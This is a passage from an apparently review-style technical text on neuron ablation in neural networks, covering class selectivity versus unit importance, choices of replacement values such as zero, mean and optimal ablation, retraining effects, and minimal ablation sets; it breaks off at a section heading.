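In the scene classifier, the units that mattered most to ski resorts also had labels that fit a ski resort, such as snow and mountains. But two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had tested three other networks and found little support for the idea that an experimenter could find the important units from their responses, without removing any. The dispute that followed is partly about what "important" means, since a unit can matter a lot to one class and very little to the average image.

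### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity, which is how much more it responds to its favourite class than to the other classes on average. They averaged the unit's output over its activation map and over all test images of a class, then calculated

$$S_u=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the average output for the favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on other places has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

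A unit can have a high index and still respond to several classes. Suppose a unit averages 6 on each of ten snowy places and 0 on the other 355 classes of Places365. If one of the ten counts as its top class, its average over the remaining 364 classes is only 0.15, so its index is 0.95. Conversely, Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low index.

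They calculated the index for units in a small network that classified handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much each removal raised the loss on test images. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have raised the loss most.

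Units that responded more selectively to one class did not tend to matter more for accuracy. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the effect of removal was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes, and got similar results.

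In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018) stated the finding more broadly, writing that "cat neurons" and other easily interpretable units were no more important than units with confusing responses. But the experiments measured selectivity for classes, and an interpretable unit need not be class-selective. For example, a unit that responds specifically to trees is easy to interpret, but its class selectivity index could be low because trees appear in so many kinds of places. The research paper leaves open whether the result extends to units selective for features other than classes.

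Morcos and colleagues also connected reliance on single units with memorisation. They trained 200 networks of identical design on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. Batch normalisation, a training technique that keeps each unit's outputs on a standard scale, made networks more robust to removal and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. This evidence is indirect, because batch normalisation changes much else about how a network learns.

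### Selectivity and accuracy on individual classes

Zhou and colleagues replied by looking at each class separately, in AlexNet and a newer network, ResNet-18. They agreed that single units barely affect overall accuracy. In the AlexNet trained on places, removing a single unit from any of the three layers they plotted never lowered it by as much as one percentage point. But the bed unit, whose removal lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, was one of many units with a large effect on particular classes. Removing the waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

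Each of these drops is the largest of 365, so it is probably exaggerated. Chance could explain a good part of a 10-point drop but very little of a 50-point one.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the accuracy drops with each unit's selectivity and its IoU, or overlap with a concept. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that less selective units tended to cause larger drops in overall accuracy. But for the worst-affected class, more selective units caused larger drops. Units with higher IoU also tended to cause larger drops in that class, though the relationship was weaker. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that units matching a concept spread their contribution over many classes.

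They also tested whether a unit's responses could predict which class would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. They trained a simple predictor on the last-layer units of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 units of two others, trained from different random starting weights. The predictor identified the right class for 38.1% of units using class selectivity and 38.7% using concept overlap. A random guess among the 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time. A unit's responses are therefore informative about its role, although the predictor was wrong for more than 60% of units. The two measures differ by three units out of 512, too few to show that concept overlap predicts better.

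To check whether removing anything from a layer would badly damage some class, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of the layer's units, one at a time. They formed the mixtures by rotation, as Bau and colleagues had done in 2017. Removing a unit generally harmed the worst-affected class more than removing a random mixture did, while the difference in overall accuracy was very small. This is good evidence that training had concentrated class information in individual units, and that the large drops in class accuracy were not simply due to the layer losing one dimension.

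The training method affects how concentrated the information becomes. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, overall accuracy barely changed, but removing a unit did less damage to its worst-affected class. Dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units during training, had a much stronger effect. When half the units in the last convolutional layer were turned off in each training batch, single units became far less important to individual classes, fewer of them matched a concept, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. But units in the previous layer became more important to individual classes, apparently to compensate.

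Batch normalisation may explain part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks unless they noted otherwise, while the AlexNet with the bed unit had none. Their networks may therefore have had fewer units on which a single class depended heavily.

### Why both results can be right

Overall accuracy and class accuracy can rank units in opposite orders. In an invented example, removing a specialist unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and affects no other class, while removing a generalist unit lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point.

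| | Largest drop in any class | Overall drop, 10 classes | Overall drop, 365 classes | Overall drop, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 20 points | 2 points | 0.05 points | 0.02 points |
| Generalist | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

With 365 classes, the generalist is about 18 times as important to overall accuracy, but the specialist is 20 times as important to the class it affects most. A selective unit is more likely to be a specialist, so selectivity can predict large drops in accuracy for single classes but small drops overall. The same is true for average loss, because images of any one class make up only a small share of the average.

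The averaging is only part of the explanation. With only ten classes, removing the specialist lowers overall accuracy more than removing the generalist does, yet Morcos and colleagues found a negative correlation in their ten-class CIFAR-10 network. That correlation came mostly from early layers, where units typically respond to edges, colours and textures. Almost every class can use such features, so the least selective units there may be the most widely useful.

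A selective unit can also help one class at the expense of others. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found 597 units in one layer of AlexNet that were more selective than the median and whose removal *improved* overall performance. Removing one of these units still tended to lower performance on the category it responded to. The median loss for that category was tiny, about 0.0002 on their scale, but clearly above zero.

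### Does a network need to learn selective units?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, approached the question from a different direction. Instead of removing units from a finished network, they trained networks to have more selective or less selective units and compared their accuracy. They did this by adding a term to the loss that the network learns to reduce:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}-\alpha\,\bar S$$

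Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\bar S$ is the average selectivity index of the units. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity raise the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting, so differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the results.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
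|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no clear change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 2.5-fold | no change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | reduced about 20-fold | about 2% lower |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | reduced 10-fold | about 1% lower |

Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet-18, even the weakest setting lowered accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good image classification.

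Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the networks had kept the same selectivity but moved it from single units to mixtures of units, where the index could not detect it. They searched for the mixture of each layer's units with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as they penalised selectivity more strongly, so the networks had not merely rearranged it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the conclusion is weakest there. Those layers are the closest counterparts of the ones in which Zhou and colleagues found the bed unit and Bau and colleagues found the ski resort units, which are the strongest evidence for important selective units.

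A network trained under a penalty on selectivity can learn another way to recognise bedrooms during training, but a finished network cannot adapt when its bed unit is removed. The 15-point drop on bedrooms therefore shows that this AlexNet relied on the unit, but not that every network must learn one like it. Similarly, the success of low-selectivity networks does not show that an ordinary network can do without its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos note that ablation can also underestimate the importance of a property that several units share, since removing one leaves the others in place.

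A network's need for class-selective units can also change during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks learning ImageNet in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle parts reduced final accuracy when applied from the start of training, but networks penalized only after the first epoch did about as well as those with no penalty. They conclude that many selective units in a finished network are left over from an early stage of training when they were useful.

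They also removed units from the finished networks, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and measured overall accuracy. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle parts of the networks, while removing the most selective units did more damage in the last part. This is one of the firmer results in the dispute because it held across ten trained networks, though all ten had the same design and training images. It also shows that selective units near the output can matter to overall accuracy as well as to single classes.

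*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) suggests that a better test of single units would make a prediction about particular images. If a network relies on single units that respond to curves, then removing one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective unit should reduce it more. If the network instead represents curves through a combination of units, removing that combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit. The random mixtures of Zhou and colleagues do not settle which is true, because they were not chosen to represent anything. Removing a mixture chosen to track beds might have reduced accuracy on the bedroom class more than removing the bed unit did.

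### Selectivity without activity

The selectivity index doesn't measure how active a unit is. A unit that averages 6 on the class it responds to most and 2 on the others scores 0.5, and so does one that averages 0.006 and 0.002. If a unit outputs $a$ through a connection of weight $w$, setting the unit to zero changes the sum in the next layer by $wa$. With equal weights, removing the less active unit changes that sum by a thousandth as much.

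Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested selectivity and activity together in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each class, they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups according to selectivity (a difference in average output) and average activity over all images. They removed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. This measure can detect damage even when the network's top answer stays the same.

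They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each group to identify the class from those units' outputs alone. Like the airplane test, a probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. The probes worked well both on units that responded more to the class than to other images and on units that responded *less* to it. Removing the units that responded less had no effect on recognising the class, even though a probe could identify it from their outputs.

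Of the 16 groups, removing the one that was both most selective and most active caused the largest average fall in all four networks. Few other groups made much difference in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. The effect varied widely between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from one layer of AlexNet lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only weak relationships because they averaged over active and inactive units with similar selectivity.

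The consistency across four networks is encouraging, but the evidence for AlexNet covers 50 classes and 2,500 images, while the evidence for the other three covers only eight classes each. The groups also contain a sixteenth of a layer's units, so the results are weak evidence of how much any one unit contributes.

### Weight size as a predictor

Given the formula $wa$, a unit's weights could also indicate its importance. Engineers often use a unit's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights, to decide which units to prune. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger norms tended to cause larger drops in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-affected class, which made the norm a more general guide than selectivity. Morcos and colleagues compared the norm with selectivity and found no relationship in their ImageNet network and a negative one in their CIFAR-10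 network. We would expect this if the norm tracks overall importance and selectivity does not.

Meyes and colleagues also found that, in their small digit network, removing a unit tended to lower overall accuracy more if its incoming weights had moved further from their random starting distribution during training. The layer they compared had only 20 units, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

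Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, report a much weaker connection between weight and importance, but they use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which connects two units. They ranked all of a network's weights by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top 10% of the two rankings shared at most about a quarter of their entries. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so large weights were more likely than others to be important, but most of the important weights were not among the largest.

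Chen and colleagues also removed blocks of weights and then retrained the networks for 20 epochs. Accuracy did not recover when they removed the largest 10% of weights. When they divided that 10% into narrower bands, removing a band around the top 0.1% caused most of the lasting damage in the two ResNets, and the networks largely recovered from losing the other bands.

This is weak evidence about units. A filter contains many weights, and its effect depends on how they combine, so a filter could matter a lot without containing any of the largest weights. Removing one weight from a large network also changes accuracy so little that the ranking is mostly noise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They report no estimate of how much their results would vary between training runs. The retraining test, like the penalty on selectivity, gives a network the chance to replace what it lost.

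### Newer tests on groups of selective units

Work from 2026 has extended the question to models other than ordinary image classifiers. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* examines a general audio model that learned from unlabelled sound and so had no classes of its own. The experimenters added a simple classifier for each task. To find class-specific units, they calculated how often a unit was active on each class and converted these frequencies into shares $p_c$ that add up to 1. They then looked for units with low entropy:

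$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Entropy ranges from 0, if a unit is active on only one class, to a maximum of about 2.3 for ten classes, if the unit is equally active on all of them. The experimenters also discarded the least active units, which avoids part of the problem with the selectivity index.

In a test on recordings of acted emotions, the experimenters set to zero 22 units that responded specifically to both anger and happiness. Accuracy fell on both emotions and changed only slightly on the others. Removing 22 random units had smaller and more scattered effects. In the music test, removing 26 shared units had improved accuracy on two other genres, but removing 26 random units changed nothing. Each group was less than 0.1% of the model's 36,864 units, so effects that random units did not reproduce are notable. But the experimenters give the size of these effects only in charts, and the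 music collection has 100 clips per genre, so a few clips could account for a visible change.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a model needs its selective units. It describes a model whose units are arranged on a simulated sheet, like neurons on the surface of the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired the model's ability to identify faces. Suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left that ability almost intact, so the impairment did not come merely from losing any group of selective units. However, the face-selective units in this model form a cluster, and the result may not hold for networks without such an arrangement.

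The clearest recent counterexample comes from radar images. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a model that reconstructs hidden parts of a radar image. Speckle, a grainy pattern inherent in radar, makes its reconstructions worse. Singh and Krishna found 36 units that responded selectively to speckle. They then ran the model on a noisy image but replaced the outputs of chosen units with their outputs on a clean version of the same scene. If the speckle-selective units caused the damage, correcting them should have improved the reconstruction.

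Correcting the speckle-selective units made the reconstruction slightly worse, by 2.5% of the quality lost to speckle. Correcting 64 other units in an early layer recovered 44.1% of the loss on new test scenes. Singh and Krishna had chosen these 64 by estimating how much changing each unit's output would improve the reconstruction, not by what the units responded to. Three random sets of 64 units from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. When they corrected the 64 chosen units but held the speckle-selective units at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

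Most of the 36 selective units lay in later layers than the 64, so position could have accounted for the difference. Singh and Krishna therefore repeated the comparison within deeper layers, using equal numbers of units chosen each way. Units chosen by their estimated effect recovered 18.8% of the loss, while selective units again made the reconstruction slightly worse. The experiment corrects outputs instead of removing units, and it measures reconstruction quality instead of accuracy on a class. Within that setting, its controls are more thorough than those of most earlier studies, and even a strong and specific response to speckle did not identify the units that could repair the damage.

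## Does it matter what replaces the removed unit?

Removing a unit means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer computes weighted sums that include a number from every unit. Singh and Krishna used values from a cleaner image, while most of the earlier experiments used zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests whether parts of language models are necessary for particular tasks, points out that zero is an arbitrary value that isn't inherently neutral for a network. The choice of value can make the measured drop in accuracy several times larger or smaller.

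### Four substitutes

Write $a_u(x)$ for the ordinary output of unit $u$ on image $x$, $M(x)$ for the intact network's answer, and $M(x;v)$ for its answer when the experimenter fixes the unit at $v$. Four choices of $v$ are common:

| Substitute | Value of $v$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How well does the network do when the unit is silent? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a_u(X')]$, the average over many images | How well does it do when the unit always gives its average output? |
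| Resampled | $a_u(x')$ for another image $x'$ drawn at random | How well does it do when the unit responds to the wrong image? |
| Optimal | $a^*=\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\,[L(M(X;v),M(X))]$ | How well can it do when the unit carries no information about the image? |

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last one in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The loss $L$ measures how far the altered network's probabilities are from the intact network's, and $a^*$ is the constant that minimizes the average loss. By definition, no other constant does better, including zero and the mean. A resampled value can't do better either, because it is a random choice among constants, so its average loss is an average of theirs and can't be lower than the lowest.

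In a convolutional network, the substitute has to fill the unit's whole activation map. Filling it with a single number erases both where in the image the unit was active and how active it was. A map from another photograph has a realistic pattern, but the activity is in the wrong places for the image being classified.

### A unit that is never off

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on most photographs and 6 on ski resorts. The only information about ski resorts in its output is that one-point difference. A second unit, in the next layer, adds the first unit's output to a signal $b$ from other units, which ranges from 0 to 3. It then subtracts 5 and sets any negative result to zero. The table shows the second unit's output when $b$ is 2.

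| Value of the first unit | Next unit's output, ski resort | Next unit's output, other place |
|---|---|---|
| Its own (6 or 5) | 3 | 2 |
| Fixed at its mean, about 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from a ski resort, 6 | 3 | 3 |

Fixing the unit at its mean removes only the one-point difference. Fixing it at zero also lowers the sum by five on every photograph, so the next unit never turns on. The network then loses $b$ as well, even though $b$ came from other units. The measured drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the loss of the unit's information and the disruption caused by setting it to zero.

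Resampling can instead give the next layer false evidence. For example, a neuron's value for a photograph of a kitchen might be replaced with its value for a photograph of a ski resort. Li and Janson call this harm "spoofing" and distinguish it from the "deletion" of information. They illustrate it with a network that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without any information from that component, the network's best prediction would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. With the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and its loss is infinite.

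The optimal constant depends on which images the experimenter uses to find it. In this example, it would be close to 5 over all 365 classes. But if the experimenter used only ski resorts, it would be 6, the network would behave exactly as before, and the unit would look useless. For single-class accuracy, the experimenter should use images of both ski resorts and other places, and give the two groups equal total weight.

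Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these substitutes on a single scale. They pair an input $x$ with a partner $x'$ from the opposite class and define the "dose" of a substitute $v$ as

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a_u(x)+a_u(x')}{2},\qquad \Delta=a_u(x')-a_u(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the unit at its own value, 0 puts it halfway between the two classes, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For a ski resort paired with another place, $m$ is 5.5 and $\Delta$ is −1. Fixing the unit at 5 is a dose of −1, but fixing it at 0 is a dose of −11, far beyond what the difference between the two photographs could produce.

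Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that judged statements true or false. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions of later components changed almost linearly. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Below −1 the response levelled off, so a result at −11 would poorly predict the response within the natural range. The dose from zero removal also varied between pairs of statements, because it depends on $m$ and $\Delta$, which the experimenter does not control.

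### When zero is harmless

VGG-16 and many other image classifiers set negative sums to zero with a step called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). After this step, a unit's output can be zero for most photographs. Fixing such a unit at zero doesn't change how the network classifies those photographs, so any loss of accuracy must come from the ones in which the unit was active. Zero was also a very common input to the later layers during training.

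The mean can be a worse choice than zero for such a unit. If the unit outputs 0 at 95% of positions and 10 at the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never produces. Fixing it at 0.5 gives every position in every photograph the same weak snow signal. This may explain why Morcos and colleagues, whose networks used ReLUs, found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero. Because of that finding, they used zero in all their ablation experiments.

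A unit can follow a ReLU without being off most of the time, as the unit in the worked example could. An experimenter can check by counting how often the unit outputs zero.

In some networks, units have no ReLU, so their outputs can be negative. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the outputs of such units in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Most units had outputs spread evenly around zero, so their mean and most common value were both close to zero. A minority had peaks elsewhere, and some had two peaks. For these, the researchers proposed "peak ablation", which fixes a unit at its most common value. They reasoned that a unit has a default output when nothing relevant is present, and that moving it away from that default adds noise.

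They then removed randomly chosen units from four models. In the only image classifier, removing half of the units lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zero or the mean as the replacement, and to 47.7% with the peak. These differences are smaller than the variation between random choices of units. Resampling lowered accuracy to 39.3%, but the substitute values came from images of random pixels, which is a harsher test than using values from another photograph. In the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy was 51.3% with the peak, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. The study supports using zero or the mean when units centre on zero, although removing half of them at once could hide differences that matter for a single unit.

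*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also found that the choice of replacement matters more when a unit's average output differs from zero. In five families of language models with average outputs very close to zero, the accuracy drops from replacing a unit's output with zero and from replacing it with its mean had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where averages often differed from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

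### Combinations that never occur

A replacement value can be ordinary for the removed unit and still create a combination of outputs that never occurred in training. Suppose one unit responds to snow and another to white ground, and both output 8 on snowy photographs and 0 on the rest. Fixing the snow unit at 0 changes the pair of outputs on snowy photographs to (0, 8), which no photograph produces in the intact network. If a later unit takes the white-ground output and subtracts the snow output and 5, it is normally off for every photograph, but on snowy ones it now outputs 8 − 0 − 5 = 3. That output may lower accuracy, even though the later unit plays no part in the network's normal work.

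Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing a unit's value with one from a real input can still produce a combination of values that does not occur naturally. Suppose the natural outputs of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one input gives $(r,0)$ and another gives $(0,r)$. Combining the first unit's value from the first input with the second unit's value from the second input gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens for nearly any shape except a rectangle with sides parallel to the units' axes.

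Grant and colleagues do not conclude that all such results are invalid. A change that has no effect on the next layer's weighted sums is harmless to claims about what the network does afterwards. A change is harmful when it activates hidden pathways like the one in the snow example, which can even produce the result the experimenter expected. Li and Janson add that the outputs of units in one layer are so closely related that almost any substitution creates an unfamiliar combination. This matters only if the later layers respond to that combination differently.

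### How much of the measured effect is disruption?

Li and Janson estimated this for GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information between words) and 12 larger processing blocks. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. They removed each of the 156 components in turn and measured the loss with each kind of substitute. They searched for the optimal constants by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

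For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. The optimal constant carries no information about the sentence, so lost information cannot explain about 89% of the loss with zero or 67% of the loss with the mean.

The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method with a careful form of resampling that took replacement values from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this resampling was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.825 for the mean, but only 0.590 for zero. An experimenter who ranked components by replacing them with zero could therefore misidentify the most important ones.

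These percentages probably overstate the problem for a single unit in an image classifier. An attention head outputs many numbers at once, which leaves more room for disruption, and GPT-2's components have no natural "off" state. Optimal ablation cannot show that removing a unit *improves* accuracy, because its loss compares the altered network with the intact one and so counts any change as harm. Measuring the loss against the correct labels would avoid this.

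### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent comparison uses accuracy. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of units most important to each of 46 tasks. They removed the same units from the language model Qwen2.5-32B in three ways and tested it on other tasks of the same kind. The "opposite input" was a nearly identical question with the opposite answer.

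| Kind of task | Drop with opposite input's value | Drop with mean | Drop with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Values from the opposite input caused drops two to eight times as large as the other substitutes did. Han and colleagues expected this because such values are "actively misleading" and push the model towards the wrong answer. They had also selected the units by estimating the effect of this same swap, which further favours larger drops from it. Neither zero nor the mean consistently caused larger drops than the other. The main finding, that removing units important to one kind of task harmed that kind more than the others, held with all three substitutes.

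*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared substitutes by how well they helped to find circuits, the sets of connections that a language model uses for a task. On GPT-2's name task, one search method had an error score of 0.03 with values from altered sentences, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with the optimal constant. But the evaluation also used altered sentences, which gave that substitute an advantage. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, where the researchers could check the answer directly, altered sentences scored lowest, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the mean and 0.77 for the optimal constant (higher is better). These results give little reason to prefer the optimal constant to the mean, which takes much less computation.

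The choice of substitute matters more in keep-only tests than in removal tests, because keep-only tests replace almost everything. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that when a small set of components in a transformer was removed, the results differed by at most seven percentage points between zero, mean and resampled values. When that set was kept and everything else was replaced, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. The substitute could therefore affect Bau and colleagues' keep-only result for ski resorts more than their removal results.

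Consistency alone is a weak reason to choose a substitute, because a substitute can cause the same disruption every time. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score other models' answers, chose zero over the mean because the results varied less.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining lets the rest of the network adjust to the missing unit. In the worked example, the next unit subtracts 5, and training could change that 5 to 0. This would restore $b$ and have the same effect as fixing the removed unit at 5. A little retraining can therefore repair the disruption without replacing any lost information.

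Further retraining can also teach other units to detect ski resorts. Suppose accuracy on a class is 80% with the network intact, 70% after a unit is removed and 79% after retraining. The 10-point drop measures how much the original network relied on the unit, plus any disruption caused by the removal. After retraining, the remaining 1-point drop measures the loss that other units haven't made up. As Li and Janson note, retraining changes the network that the experimenter set out to study. A fair test would also retrain the intact network for the same length of time, since extra training might raise its accuracy too.

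Li and Janson discuss another option, training the network with dropout from the start so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing. Setting a unit to zero then causes less disruption. But dropout also trains the network to spread the same information over many units. This reduces the reliance on single units that the experimenter wants to measure, as Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet.

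## Which set of units is chosen when several would do?

Training with dropout spreads information over many units, but units in networks trained without it also carry overlapping information. To stop a network from recognising ski resorts, an experimenter may have to remove several units together, and more than one set of units may have that effect. The choice of set then determines which units seem to matter.

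### The smallest set that reaches a target

The problem needs a target, because a network can be bad at recognising ski resorts to different degrees. Let $A_{-K}(c)$ be the network's accuracy on class $c$ without the ablation set $K$, as before, and let $\tau$ be the highest accuracy that counts as failure, such as 55%. A smallest ablation set solves

$$\min_K\ |K|\quad\text{subject to}\quad A_{-K}(c)\le\tau$$

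where $|K|$ is the number of units in $K$.

An experimenter with no preference for small sets could reach the target with a set that includes irrelevant units. If removing five units is enough, removing the same five and 15 irrelevant ones will usually be enough too, and all 20 would look important. If a set is as small as possible, every unit in it is needed, because otherwise a smaller set would also reach the target. Removing fewer units also tends to reduce accuracy on other classes less. In Bau and colleagues' network, removing the top 20 units for ski resorts led to about 200 fewer correct answers in other classes.

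However, a set's size is only a rough guide to how much removing it lowers accuracy on other classes. Suppose that removing one unit lowers ski resort accuracy to 55% and accuracy on every other class by 5 points, while removing two other units lowers ski resort accuracy to 55% and affects no other class. The single unit is the smaller set, but the pair is more specific to ski resorts.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed fixed numbers of top-ranked units, 4 and 20. They did not search for the smallest set, so smaller sets might have lowered accuracy on ski resorts just as much.

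The smallest-set rule is more common in other fields. In neuroscience, Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, study "vital sets", which are sets of neurons whose silencing eliminates a behaviour, and note that researchers typically want the smallest ones. They cite a fruit fly experiment in which suppressing one pair of neurons eliminated certain feeding behaviours. For language models, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) defines a minimal critical set of neurons whose removal lowers performance by more than a chosen amount. Its search found the same neurons in repeated runs, given suitable settings and long enough texts, though a search this consistent can still miss a smaller set every time.

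In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) set a maximum number of units to remove from an image classifier and looked for the set whose removal would most change which image patches activated a given unit in the next layer. With this method, the experimenter doesn't have to decide how much damage the removal should cause, but does have to choose the maximum set size, and the set may include units that contribute nothing.

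Sometimes removing sets of different sizes gives the same accuracy. If accuracy on a class falls to 54% after 12 units are removed and stays there after 13, 14 and 15, the smallest-set rule gives 12. Measured curves are rarely so flat. With 100 photographs of ski resorts, an accuracy of 53.5% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If accuracy were 54.0% after 16 removals and 53.5% after 20, the last four removals would account for only one more misclassified photograph. It would be reasonable to report the smallest size whose accuracy is within a standard error of the lowest point on the curve.

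### A network with four units

A hypothetical network shows what the smallest set can leave out. It recognises a ski resort when unit $a$ and at least one of units $b$, $c$ and $d$ are on. For example, unit $a$ might respond to snow and the other three to ski lifts. All four are on in a typical photograph of a ski resort.

| Units removed | Does the network still succeed? | Can the experimenter put any unit back without restoring success? |
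|---|---|---|
| $\{a\}$ | No | No |
| $\{a,b\}$ | No | Yes, $b$ |
| $\{b,c\}$ | Yes | Not applicable |
| $\{b,c,d\}$ | No | No |

Four units form 16 possible sets, including the empty one. Removing any of the eight sets that contain $a$ makes the network fail, and so does removing $\{b,c,d\}$. Of these nine sets, only $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c,d\}$ are minimal, meaning that keeping any one of their units in the network would prevent the failure. A minimum set is one for which no smaller set causes failure, and here only $\{a\}$ qualifies. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than necessary, as $\{b,c,d\}$ is with three units instead of one.

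An experimenter who reports only $\{a\}$ leaves out $b$, although $b$ helps the network classify the concept. If $c$ and $d$ are missing, the network depends entirely on $b$. A reader who saw only the smallest set might conclude that the network recognises ski resorts by their snow and ignores the lifts.

The smallest set to keep differs from the smallest set to remove. This network needs two units to succeed, so the smallest sets to keep are $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{a,d\}$. Units that duplicate one another make a network harder to break by removal but easier to run on a few units. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found a large difference between the two sizes in one layer of a network that classified small images. The network lost its ability to classify only after the 250 highest-ranked neurons were removed,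 yet keeping 100 of them was enough for full performance. In another case, removing 70 neurons disabled the network, and keeping only those 70 had almost no effect on it.

### Checking that a set has no idle members

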